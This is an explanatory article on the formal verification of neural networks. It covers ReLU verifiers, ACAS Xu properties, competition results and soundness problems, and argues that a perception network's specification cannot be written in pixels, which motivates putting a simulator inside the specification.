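# Formal verification of neural network perception: the missing specification and the use of simulators

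## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program meets a stated requirement. Researchers first developed it for conventional software, and over roughly the past decade they have extended it to neural networks, programs that a learning algorithm produces from examples rather than from written instructions. A car that brakes for pedestrians may depend on a network that interprets camera images, so a proof that the network always gets the scene right would be very useful. Such networks are especially hard to verify because nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what that proof should establish. One line of research addresses this problem by including a simulator, the program that draws the images, in the statement to be proved.

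### Functions and specifications

Once training is over, a network is a fixed function from numbers to numbers. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the values it receives by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear rule to every result. A very common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, layer *i* computes Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Wᵢ are the weights and Bᵢ the constants. Each step is simple arithmetic, but the network is difficult to analyse because there are many steps and the individual weights mean nothing to a human reader.

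A specification is a precise statement of the form "for every input x in this set, the output f(x) satisfies this condition".

A small example shows how to prove that a network meets a specification. The network has one input x and two ReLU units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. The specification is that the output lies between 0 and 1 for every x between −1 and 1. Testing x = 0.3 and x = −0.8 gives 0.3 and 0.8, but this checks only two of the infinitely many inputs in the interval. A proof can cover them all with two cases. If x is zero or more, max(0, −x) is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, max(0, x) is zero and the output is −x, which also lies between 0 and 1. The proof does not cover inputs outside the interval, such as x = 2, where the output is 2.

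The cases for two units are few enough to list in a paragraph, but 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so practical tools need more efficient methods than listing them all.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification. It can report that the property holds, produce a counterexample (an input from the specified set whose output breaks the condition), or stop without an answer. Many verifiers work by searching for a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early verifier that could handle networks of a few hundred units. It treats every question as a search for an input that violates the property, and the property is proved if no such input can exist.

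A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A complete verifier may also be impractical, because it can take days or centuries to finish. Soundness is essential for safety, because wrongly declaring a property proved is more dangerous than often failing to give an answer.

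Trusting a proof about a neural network also means trusting the software that produced it, which can give wrong answers even when its method is sound. Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of their method are sound and complete, but their implementation uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and they acknowledge that their safeguards do not guarantee protection against rounding errors. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the field's annual contest, which awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The winning tool had 1 incorrect answer, and the fourth-place tool, which solved 2,637 instances, had 94. An unfinished newcomer had 955. These counts include cases where a tool claimed to have found a counterexample but failed to supply it. To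 catch bugs in verifiers, the contest now includes problems built so that the right answer is known in advance.

### What testing can establish

The usual alternative to proof is testing. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of the situations it meets. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate consistent with *n* passes at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

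3,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000. For a system that makes one decision a second, that is a failure about every 17 minutes. The bound also holds only if the tester draws the tests from the conditions of real use. If all 3,000 tests took place on sunny afternoons, they bound the failure rate only for sunny afternoons.

A proof covers every input in the set, however rare, so it requires no assumption about how often each input occurs. It does not cover inputs outside the set. Before anything can be proved, there must be a rule that defines the acceptable answers for the whole set, whereas testing requires correct answers only for the cases tried, which a person can supply one at a time.

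### ACAS Xu: a network with a specification

For some networks that rule is easy to write. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft (the "ownship") whether to turn to avoid another aircraft (the "intruder"). It was originally a lookup table from sensor measurements to advice, but the table took over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, its developers trained 45 small networks that together fit in less than 3 megabytes. These networks are an early prototype, and they have been a standard test problem for verifiers ever since.

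Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance between the two aircraft, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advice. The last two select one of the 45 networks, and the other five are that network's inputs. The network outputs one score each for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn and a strong right turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

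Every input is a distance, an angle or a speed, with a unit, so an engineer can state a requirement directly in terms of what the network receives. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties. Their property φ₃ concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. In full, it covers every input for which

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, which is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead;
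- the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) would be exactly head-on;
- the ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second;
- the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second;

and it requires that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks in question, in a little under eight hours of computing. The property leaves out three networks, for encounters where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation is a minute or more away.

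This guarantee holds over a continuous range of encounters, but it is modest. At those speeds the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so seen from above they meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees. φ₃ also doesn't require the turn to be a good one, so a network that always picked the worse direction would satisfy it.

A specification can also be wrong. Property φ₂ requires that, when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the requirement was wrong. Checking another property, φ₈, revealed a disagreement between a network and the original table that did call for retraining. In both cases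 the verifier correctly found a violation, but people who knew the system had to determine whether the network or the property was wrong.

There is a larger gap between properties like φ₃ and the system's purpose of preventing collisions. φ₃ concerns one run of one network, but in flight the system works in a closed loop. Each second it takes measurements and gives advice, and the aircraft's response affects the next measurements. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop under generous assumptions, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. They found collisions, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, usually within a minute of computing. In one of them, the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's track when the networks' advice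 turned it back into danger.

Bak and Tran's comparison with random simulation shows how easily testing can miss failures. Earlier evaluations of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so they ran a hundred batches of that size. For encounters in which the aircraft start at different heights and converge, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, or about seven in 150 million encounters. Most batches must have had no collisions. By the 3/n rule, a batch with no collisions bounds the failure rate at 1 in 500,000. That bound is correct, since the rate under this sampling is nearer 1 in 21 million, but it doesn't rule out collisions.

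### Certification and operating conditions

Proofs of this kind interest industry largely because of certification, the process in which an authority accepts evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aircraft software must be certified if its failure could kill people. Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis prepared jointly with Airbus, concluded that systems based on machine learning could not yet be certified because they could not meet some of the objectives.

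The words "for a stated use" matter because safety evidence always refers to some range of circumstances. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which its developer declares that it is meant to work. For a car, it might be motorways in daylight without snow. For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran took the conditions from the ranges used in training: distances up to 60,760 feet, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 feet per second, and any angle. These are limits on the numbers the networks receive, so anyone can copy them directly into a specification.

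They are also easy to tighten when a proof fails. Bak and Tran found collisions over the full range, but they could prove the loop safe after restricting the ownship to speeds of at least 1,000 feet per second. The proof applies to a modified system that rounds its measurements to a grid before running the networks, not to the original one. The example still shows that a developer can get a stronger guarantee by accepting a smaller domain.

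*Verification of the learned model*, guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson from a British programme on the safety of autonomous systems, calls for verification to cover all the requirements and operating conditions of the intended use. It also calls for properties that are meaningful in context. For a self-driving car, robustness to changes in weather is more informative than robustness to changes in image contrast. These two demands are hard to meet with a camera because none of the network's inputs represents weather, although anyone can compute contrast from the pixels.

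### Perception and reasoning

It helps to separate two jobs that a driving network does. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, the paper that proposed putting a simulator inside the verification problem, write f for the whole network, which takes an image x and produces a decision. They divide it in two. The perception module p turns the image into facts about the scene, such as how many pedestrians there are and where. The reasoning module r turns those facts into a decision, such as braking. The whole network applies p and then r:

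f(x) = r(p(x)).

Many driving networks have no such boundary, since developers often get better results by training the whole network at once. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept that the division may look like a step backwards, but defend it on safety grounds. A requirement such as "do not run over pedestrians" splits into detecting every pedestrian and avoiding every pedestrian detected, and each part is easier to state than the whole. A developer could also prove p once and then check r separately against each country's traffic rules.

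The simulator g is a function that turns scene parameters s into an image, x = g(s). The parameters, drawn from a set S, are numbers that describe the positions, lighting, weather and camera placement in a scene.

In these terms, ACAS Xu is a reasoning module with no perception module in front of it. Its inputs bypass perception completely, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out, because sensors and radio links supply the intruder's position before any network runs. If the aircraft had only a camera, the first line of φ₃, a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, would have to become the set of all pictures the camera could take of any aircraft at that range, in any light and against any sky. The specification would have to define which arrays of pixels belong to that set.

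## How do the proof methods work, and how far do they reach?

Even with a specification, a verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs with a finite amount of work. Exact methods divide the inputs into cases and solve every case. Over-approximation computes limits that the output cannot exceed. This is much faster, but the limits are often too loose to show whether the network meets the specification. The strongest current tools combine the two methods.

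A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to compare them. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

z₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂.

The largest value y can take is 1, for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The specification "y ≤ c" is therefore true exactly when c is 1 or more. The methods differ in how many of the true specifications they can prove.

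### Why ReLU units multiply the cases

A ReLU unit becomes linear as soon as the sign of its z is known, because its output is then simply z or 0. With two units there are four combinations of signs:

| Signs | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Fast algorithms for such problems have existed for decades. Solving all four proves that y ≤ 1, but each additional unit can double the number of rows.

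A unit doubles the number of cases only if its input can change sign within the specified set. If x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.6, then z₁ is at least 0.2 and z₂ at least 0.1. Both units are then *stable*, and the single formula 2x₁ − 1 covers the whole set. Over the full square, both units are *unstable*. The difficulty of a proof depends heavily on the number of unstable units, which usually grows with the size of the input set.

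### Exact methods

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that satisfy a logical combination of statements, here linear equations and inequalities. It proves y ≤ 1.2 by searching for an input that gives y > 1.2 and showing that none exists.

Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, does this by extending the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It starts by leaving out the rule that connects each h to its z. Its first assignment might be x₁ = x₂ = 0, h₁ = 1.3 and h₂ = 0. The linear equations hold, but h₁ should be 0 because z₁ is 0. Raising z₁ to 1.3 would repair the unit, but x₁ − x₂ never exceeds 1. Lowering h₁ to 0 would also repair it, but then y is too small unless h₂ rises, which breaks the other unit. If repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into z₁ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≤ 0 and continues in each half. Because it delays these splits, it may never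 have to split some units. Its successor, Marabou, extends the approach to more kinds of network.

Solvers can also learn from failed cases. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ is 0 and y equals h₂, which is at most 1. That rules out y > 1.2 whatever the sign of z₂, so the solver can record that z₁ must be positive and skip the remaining combinations where z₁ ≤ 0. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, relies on this technique.

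Mixed-integer programming expresses the same cases as a single optimisation problem. For each unstable unit it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Since each z here lies between −1 and 1, the unit becomes four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a, h ≤ z + 1 − a.

When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. When a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. General-purpose optimisation software can then find the maximum of y, which is 1.

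### What the hardness result says

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time on some problems, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists.

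A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT problem. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one unit can test one clause. For example, ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 if the clause "A or B or not C" fails and 0 if it holds. Network inputs can also take fractional values between 0 and 1, but two more units per variable can detect them, because in that range ReLU(A) − 2·ReLU(A − ½) is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1. An input that passes all these tests exists only if the clauses have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network with one hidden layer would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

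The hardness result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that three tools solved all 100 networks in a benchmark that encodes random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. The hardness result still means that no tool can be guaranteed to finish in reasonable time on every network, unless it sometimes answers "unknown".

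### Over-approximation

Interval bounds are the simplest way to avoid splitting into cases. Since z₁ and z₂ each lie between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. Computing these bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bound of 2 is loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. They can't both be 1, since h₁ = 1 requires x₂ = 0 and h₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 1. In a deep network, the looseness grows with each layer.

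Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. It replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the best line above it is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 1 this is (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + ½.

The x₂ terms cancel, and since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 1.5. CROWN, an influential method of this kind from 2018, works back from the output to the inputs, replacing each unit with one of that unit's lines. To find an upper limit on the output, it uses the line above the unit if the unit's coefficient is positive and the line below if it is negative. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

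The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(z) is never less than αz. With α = 1 for both units, the example gives y ≥ 2x₁ − 1, which can be as low as −1. With α = 0 for both, it gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. α-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, adjusts these slopes automatically to make the bound as tight as possible.

The same linear limit appears in both families of methods. If the mixed-integer program allows a to take any value between 0 and 1, adding the inequalities h ≤ a and h ≤ z + 1 − a gives 2h ≤ z + 1, which is the same line as before. Optimisation software starts from this relaxed problem, so exact methods benefit from tight limits too. If the only known limits on each z were −10 and 10, the line would be (z + 10)/2 and the first limit on y would be 10.5.

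When an over-approximation fails to prove a property, the property may still be true. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify networks that locate landmarks in an image, such as points on a parked aircraft. They compute a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce. A mixed-integer program then searches this set for an output that puts the landmarks too far from their true positions. If it finds none, the network is robust for the images covered. If it finds one, the result is "unknown", because the network may never produce that output.

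### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts with bounds that take little compute and divides the problem only where those bounds are too loose to prove the property. Suppose the goal is to prove y ≤ 1. Linear relaxation gives only y ≤ 1.5, so the verifier splits the problem by the sign of z₁.

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, and y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 1. This half is finished, with no need to split on z₂.
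- If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ exactly, and y ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 this is still 1.5, so this half needs another split.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 1.

The proof needs three final cases instead of four, but in a larger network one early success can remove an enormous number of combinations. A verifier can also use the condition that created a case. When both signs are positive, y = 2x₁ − 1, which can be as low as −1 over the whole square. But y also equals z₁ + z₂, and neither term is negative in this case, so y is at least 0. The β in α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification contest in 2025 and 2026, refers to a fast way of including such conditions.

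Another option is to cut the input set into smaller pieces, which works well when there are few inputs. In the example, enough cuts prove y ≤ 1.01, but with these linear limits no finite number of rectangles proves y ≤ 1. The line z₂ = 0 passes through the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y is already 1, so z₂ remains unstable in whichever rectangle contains that corner. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, cuts the inputs for small problems and splits on the units for larger ReLU networks.

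| Specification | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Branch and bound on units |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 2 | proved | proved | proved |
| y ≤ 1.5 | unknown | proved | proved |
| y ≤ 1 | unknown | unknown | proved |
| y ≤ 0.9 | unknown | unknown | counterexample |

Most tools search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof, typically by following the gradient of the output towards a violation. In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen entered a simple verifier in the contest to measure how far such basic steps go. It ran a gradient search, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without ever splitting the problem into cases. Ladner and colleagues list it ninth out of 13.

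### What current tools can solve

The contest, VNN-COMP, gives every tool the same networks, specifications and time limits on rented machines of equal cost. The most powerful machine available in 2025 had a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The time limits were 20 seconds for each of the smallest problems, 100 seconds for several image benchmarks and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. When a tool leaves a problem unsolved, it has therefore only failed to solve it quickly on modest hardware, and would solve some of these problems with more time.

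In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. It proved the property in 1,493 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,082. The 95% is inflated by 1,080 problems on tiny text classifiers with 128 hidden units, all of which it solved. All 124 unsolved problems involve image classifiers.

A selection of the results of Kaulen and colleagues shows how uneven the difficulty is:

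| Benchmark | Parameters | Network inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
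| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

In 2017, some ACAS Xu properties took days to check, and a few runs never finished. Three tools now solve the full set within the two-minute limit.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner had no trouble with the largest network in the table, while the smallest image networks were the hardest. The size of the input set matters more. Some of the VGG-16 specifications let only one pixel change, so few units become unstable. In another benchmark, MetaRoom, the network must still recognise an object after the camera moves. The winner solved 99 of 100 problems, but the camera shifts by only around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees.

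Relusplitter provides more direct evidence that unstable units make a problem hard. It rewrites a network to have more unstable units while computing exactly the same function. On a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the problems and the next best tool solved 35%. This also means that two developers could train networks that behave identically and find that only one is practical to verify.

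Attention layers, the main component of the transformers used in most recent AI systems, pose a different difficulty because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If p and q lie between 0 and 1, the best linear lower and upper limits on their product are max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). At p = q = ½, these limits allow any value from 0 to ½, although the true product is ¼. Splitting the ranges of p and q narrows this gap but never closes it, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split.

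Transformers also normally use layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) notes that verifiers bound this division loosely. Batch normalisation is easier to bound because after training it multiplies by and adds fixed numbers. The designers of the transformer benchmark used it instead, and limited the networks to two or three layers. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The designers also removed images that a simple bound could verify or a standard attack could break, so the 62.5% solve rate applies to problems of intermediate difficulty.

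The 2026 contest expanded the main track to 3,373 problems and added the transformer benchmark to it, but the benchmark still used the same two small networks. A standard base-size vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many.

### What a "proved" answer is worth

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such test for a claim that no counterexample exists. If a tool wrongly reports "proved", the mistake goes unnoticed unless someone else finds a counterexample.

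SoundnessBench, by the α,β-CROWN team, is one of the contest's benchmarks with known answers. Every problem in it has a counterexample that standard attacks struggle to find, so a tool is wrong if it reports any of them as proved. NeuralSAT and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, both use methods that are sound in theory, but in 2025 NeuralSAT reported 12 of the 50 problems as proved and CORA reported 18.

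Other errors came from answers that were never full proofs. SobolBox estimates a network's output range from sample points, and its developers describe its "proved" answers as unsound. On the 1,080 text-classifier problems, it received credit for 795 proofs under one of the contest's two scoring rules. The winner found counterexamples to 647 of those problems, so at most 433 of the properties can be true. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the tool NNV reported 190 of 200 properties proved, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflict with a counterexample. NNV's developers say it can use a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees for larger networks, which may explain the conflicts.

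The two scoring rules treated these conflicts differently. Under the first, a counterexample had to violate the property exactly when the organisers reran it, and NNV came first on CIFAR-100. The second allowed a tolerance of one millionth, so NNV's 19 wrong answers earned penalties and it came last. The 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench also earned points under the first rule and penalties under the second.

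The organisers needed a tolerance because of rounding. Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the running network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Rounding means that the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

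Rounding in either the verifier or the deployed network can undermine a proof. The verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding upper limits up and lower limits down. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but as of 2026 only for runs on a CPU, not a GPU. The deployed network may round differently from the verifier, but this doesn't threaten a property that holds with a margin much larger than the rounding error. The property y ≤ 1 in the example has no margin. Rounding rarely determines an ordinary network's answer, but a supplier could design a network in which it does, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic is weak evidence for software from an untrusted source.

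Tolerances cause a further problem because they change the property being checked. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1, and a counterexample counts as valid if it comes within 0.0001 of violating it. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 1, so it would qualify. One tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and the rules would accept both answers. In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs and kept one of 0.0001 on outputs, but a counterexample that needs the output tolerance no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is also subject to rounding, so borderline cases remain.

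A correct proof is also of little use if the tool misread the specification. Until 2026, the contest's specification format had no precisely defined syntax, and each team wrote its own program to read it. These programs differed slightly. The new version has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it.

A stronger safeguard is to make the verifier produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate and much simpler program can check. For y ≤ 1 in the example, a certificate would list the three final cases and say how to combine the input limits in each:

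- For z₁ ≤ 0, add half of x₁ ≤ 1 to half of x₂ ≤ 1. This gives (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1.
- For z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, double x₁ ≤ 1 and subtract 1. This gives 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1.
- For z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, add x₁ ≤ 1 to −x₂ ≤ 0. This gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that the line used for h₂ in the first case lies above the ReLU, and that the sums are correct. It can do this with exact fractions. Finding the right cases and multipliers may take hours of search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Farkas' lemma, a result in linear algebra, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

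With a certificate, it matters much less how the verifier works or who wrote it. This is becoming a practical concern, since its developers built vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proof certificates as a longer-term goal for the contest and cite research from 2022 and 2025 on producing them, some of it by NeuralSAT's developers. The 2026 rules still required a counterexample for every claimed violation but no certificate for a claimed proof. One obstacle is size, since a certificate must account for every case in the search and a hard problem can have a very large number of cases. An exact certificate also applies to the network as computed with real numbers, so rounding in the deployed version still needs a margin or a separate analysis.

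## Why can nobody write down what a perception network should do?

Engineers could write specifications for the ACAS Xu networks, but Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that nobody can write one for a network that reads camera images. Their example is a requirement any car maker would want to prove: in any image that contains pedestrians, the network detects all of them, whatever the weather or camera angle.

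In English, this requirement has the two parts of a specification, a set of inputs (the images that contain pedestrians) and a condition on the output. A verifier needs both parts defined in terms of pixel values, and nobody has such a definition for either.

### The two missing parts

An image classifier that reads 224 × 224 pixels in three colours receives 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 255. That allows 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible images, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Almost all of them look like static on an untuned television. A tiny share are pictures that a camera could take of a street, and no known formula separates these from the rest.

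A specification that covers every possible pixel array, including static, doesn't work either. Suppose it requires that any two images that differ by at most a small amount ε get the same answer, a property known as global robustness. A picture of a pedestrian can be turned into a picture of an empty road in steps no larger than ε. The answer has to stay the same at every step, so both pictures get the same answer. This argument applies to any two images, so only a network that gives every image the same answer can meet the requirement.

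The specification should therefore cover only the inputs the network will receive in use. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this set the data manifold and note that it usually has no precise mathematical definition.

The property is missing too. In ACAS Xu the distance to the intruder is one of the inputs, so a requirement can refer to it. An image x has an entry for the brightness of each pixel and none for the number of pedestrians. "The network finds every pedestrian in x" refers to a fact that x does not state. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write what remains of the specification as

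for all x in ?, ?(f(x)).

The two gaps are closely connected. If someone could define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, the property for a yes-or-no detector would be trivial, because the right answer would be "yes" for every image in the set. In ACAS Xu's property φ₃, for example, the input ranges describe the danger, and the condition on the output is one line. For a camera, nearly all the difficulty is in defining sets of images.

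Defining the word "pedestrian" more carefully doesn't help much. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which would exclude someone in a wheelchair. The white paper suggests writing "person" instead, which better matches what the developer means but still doesn't describe a person in pixels. A developer could also define a pedestrian as an arrangement of legs, torso, arms and head, but nobody can specify a leg or a torso in pixels either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this a grounding problem.

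### The circularity, and its limits

A formula that correctly gave the number and position of the pedestrians in any image would itself be a pedestrian detector, and the developer could install it in the car instead of the network. Girard-Satabin and colleagues conclude that anyone with such a formula would already have solved the original problem.

Their own toy problem is an exception, because its specification is easy to write. The images are small grids of black and white pixels, each white pixel is an obstacle, and the network must raise an alert exactly when at least one pixel in the bottom half is white. This specification is also a perfect detector, which a programmer could code in one line. People usually turn to machine learning when they have examples of correct answers but no algorithm for computing them, so it is unsurprising that they have no specification either.

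The argument doesn't cover every possible specification, though, because a specification can be much simpler than a program that meets it. A sorting program is correct if its output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as its input, but this definition doesn't include a method for sorting. Likewise, a definition of "image x contains a pedestrian" could be correct but useless as a detector. One candidate is that there is some scene, with a pedestrian in view, from which the camera would record x. A car's computer using this definition would have to search through every possible scene for each new image. A verifier can instead start from the scenes and check what the network does with the images they produce.

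The circularity therefore applies to formulas that compute the answer directly from the pixels. A specification that defines the answer in terms of the scene avoids it, but somebody then has to describe mathematically how a scene becomes an image.

There are also images for which no pixel formula could be right. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus can produce the same pixels as a real person standing in front of the bus, but the right answer is different. A specification written in terms of scenes would at least reveal the conflict, because no network could satisfy it until the developer excluded one of the scenes or accepted "pedestrian" as an answer for both.

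*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) accepts the circularity and uses a second network as the definition. For example, a developer could require the driving network to slow down whenever a "specification network" detects a stop sign. The paper suggests that companies could share such networks, or that regulators and testing bodies could provide them. A proof would then establish that the two networks agree, including on images where the specification network is wrong. The approach also leaves open which inputs the requirement should cover, because a specification network may detect stop signs in static.

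### Properties that cover part of the task

Even without a complete specification, a developer can state some properties that a good perception network should have. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, calls it "very hard, if not impossible" to specify a task that imitates human perception, but lists many such properties. For example, a network that detects cars should give the same answer when the car in the picture moves sideways or gets larger.

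Other partial properties concern the outputs over time. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Several of its sensors had detected her, but the perception system did not settle on one class of object and so could not predict her path. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a logic for stating requirements over time, for example that an object keeps the same class from one frame to the next. A computer can check this requirement on recorded drives without being given the object's true class.

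Properties like these can reveal serious faults, but a network that never reports anything satisfies all of them, since its output doesn't change when a car moves and it never assigns an inconsistent class. Proving them shows only that a network is consistent, and showing that it is correct would require a further property.

The 2018 survey also defines a network as robust if it gives similar answers on images rendered from similar scenes. This definition put a renderer into a formal property about a year before CAMUS, but the silent network satisfies it too. CAMUS, by Girard-Satabin and colleagues, goes further by comparing the network's output with the scene parameters, which contain the right answer.

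### Does the network need its own specification?

The clearest published dissent comes from Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. In the version of October 2017 they write that formally specifying the behaviour of a machine-learning component "may be unnecessary". They recommend specifying the whole system instead. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the 2018 survey writes such a specification as

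always (vehicle moving ⇒ distance to every other object > Δ),

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. There are no pixels in this formula and no definition of a pedestrian. It also puts perception errors in proportion, because misreading a distant billboard matters only if it makes the car do something dangerous.

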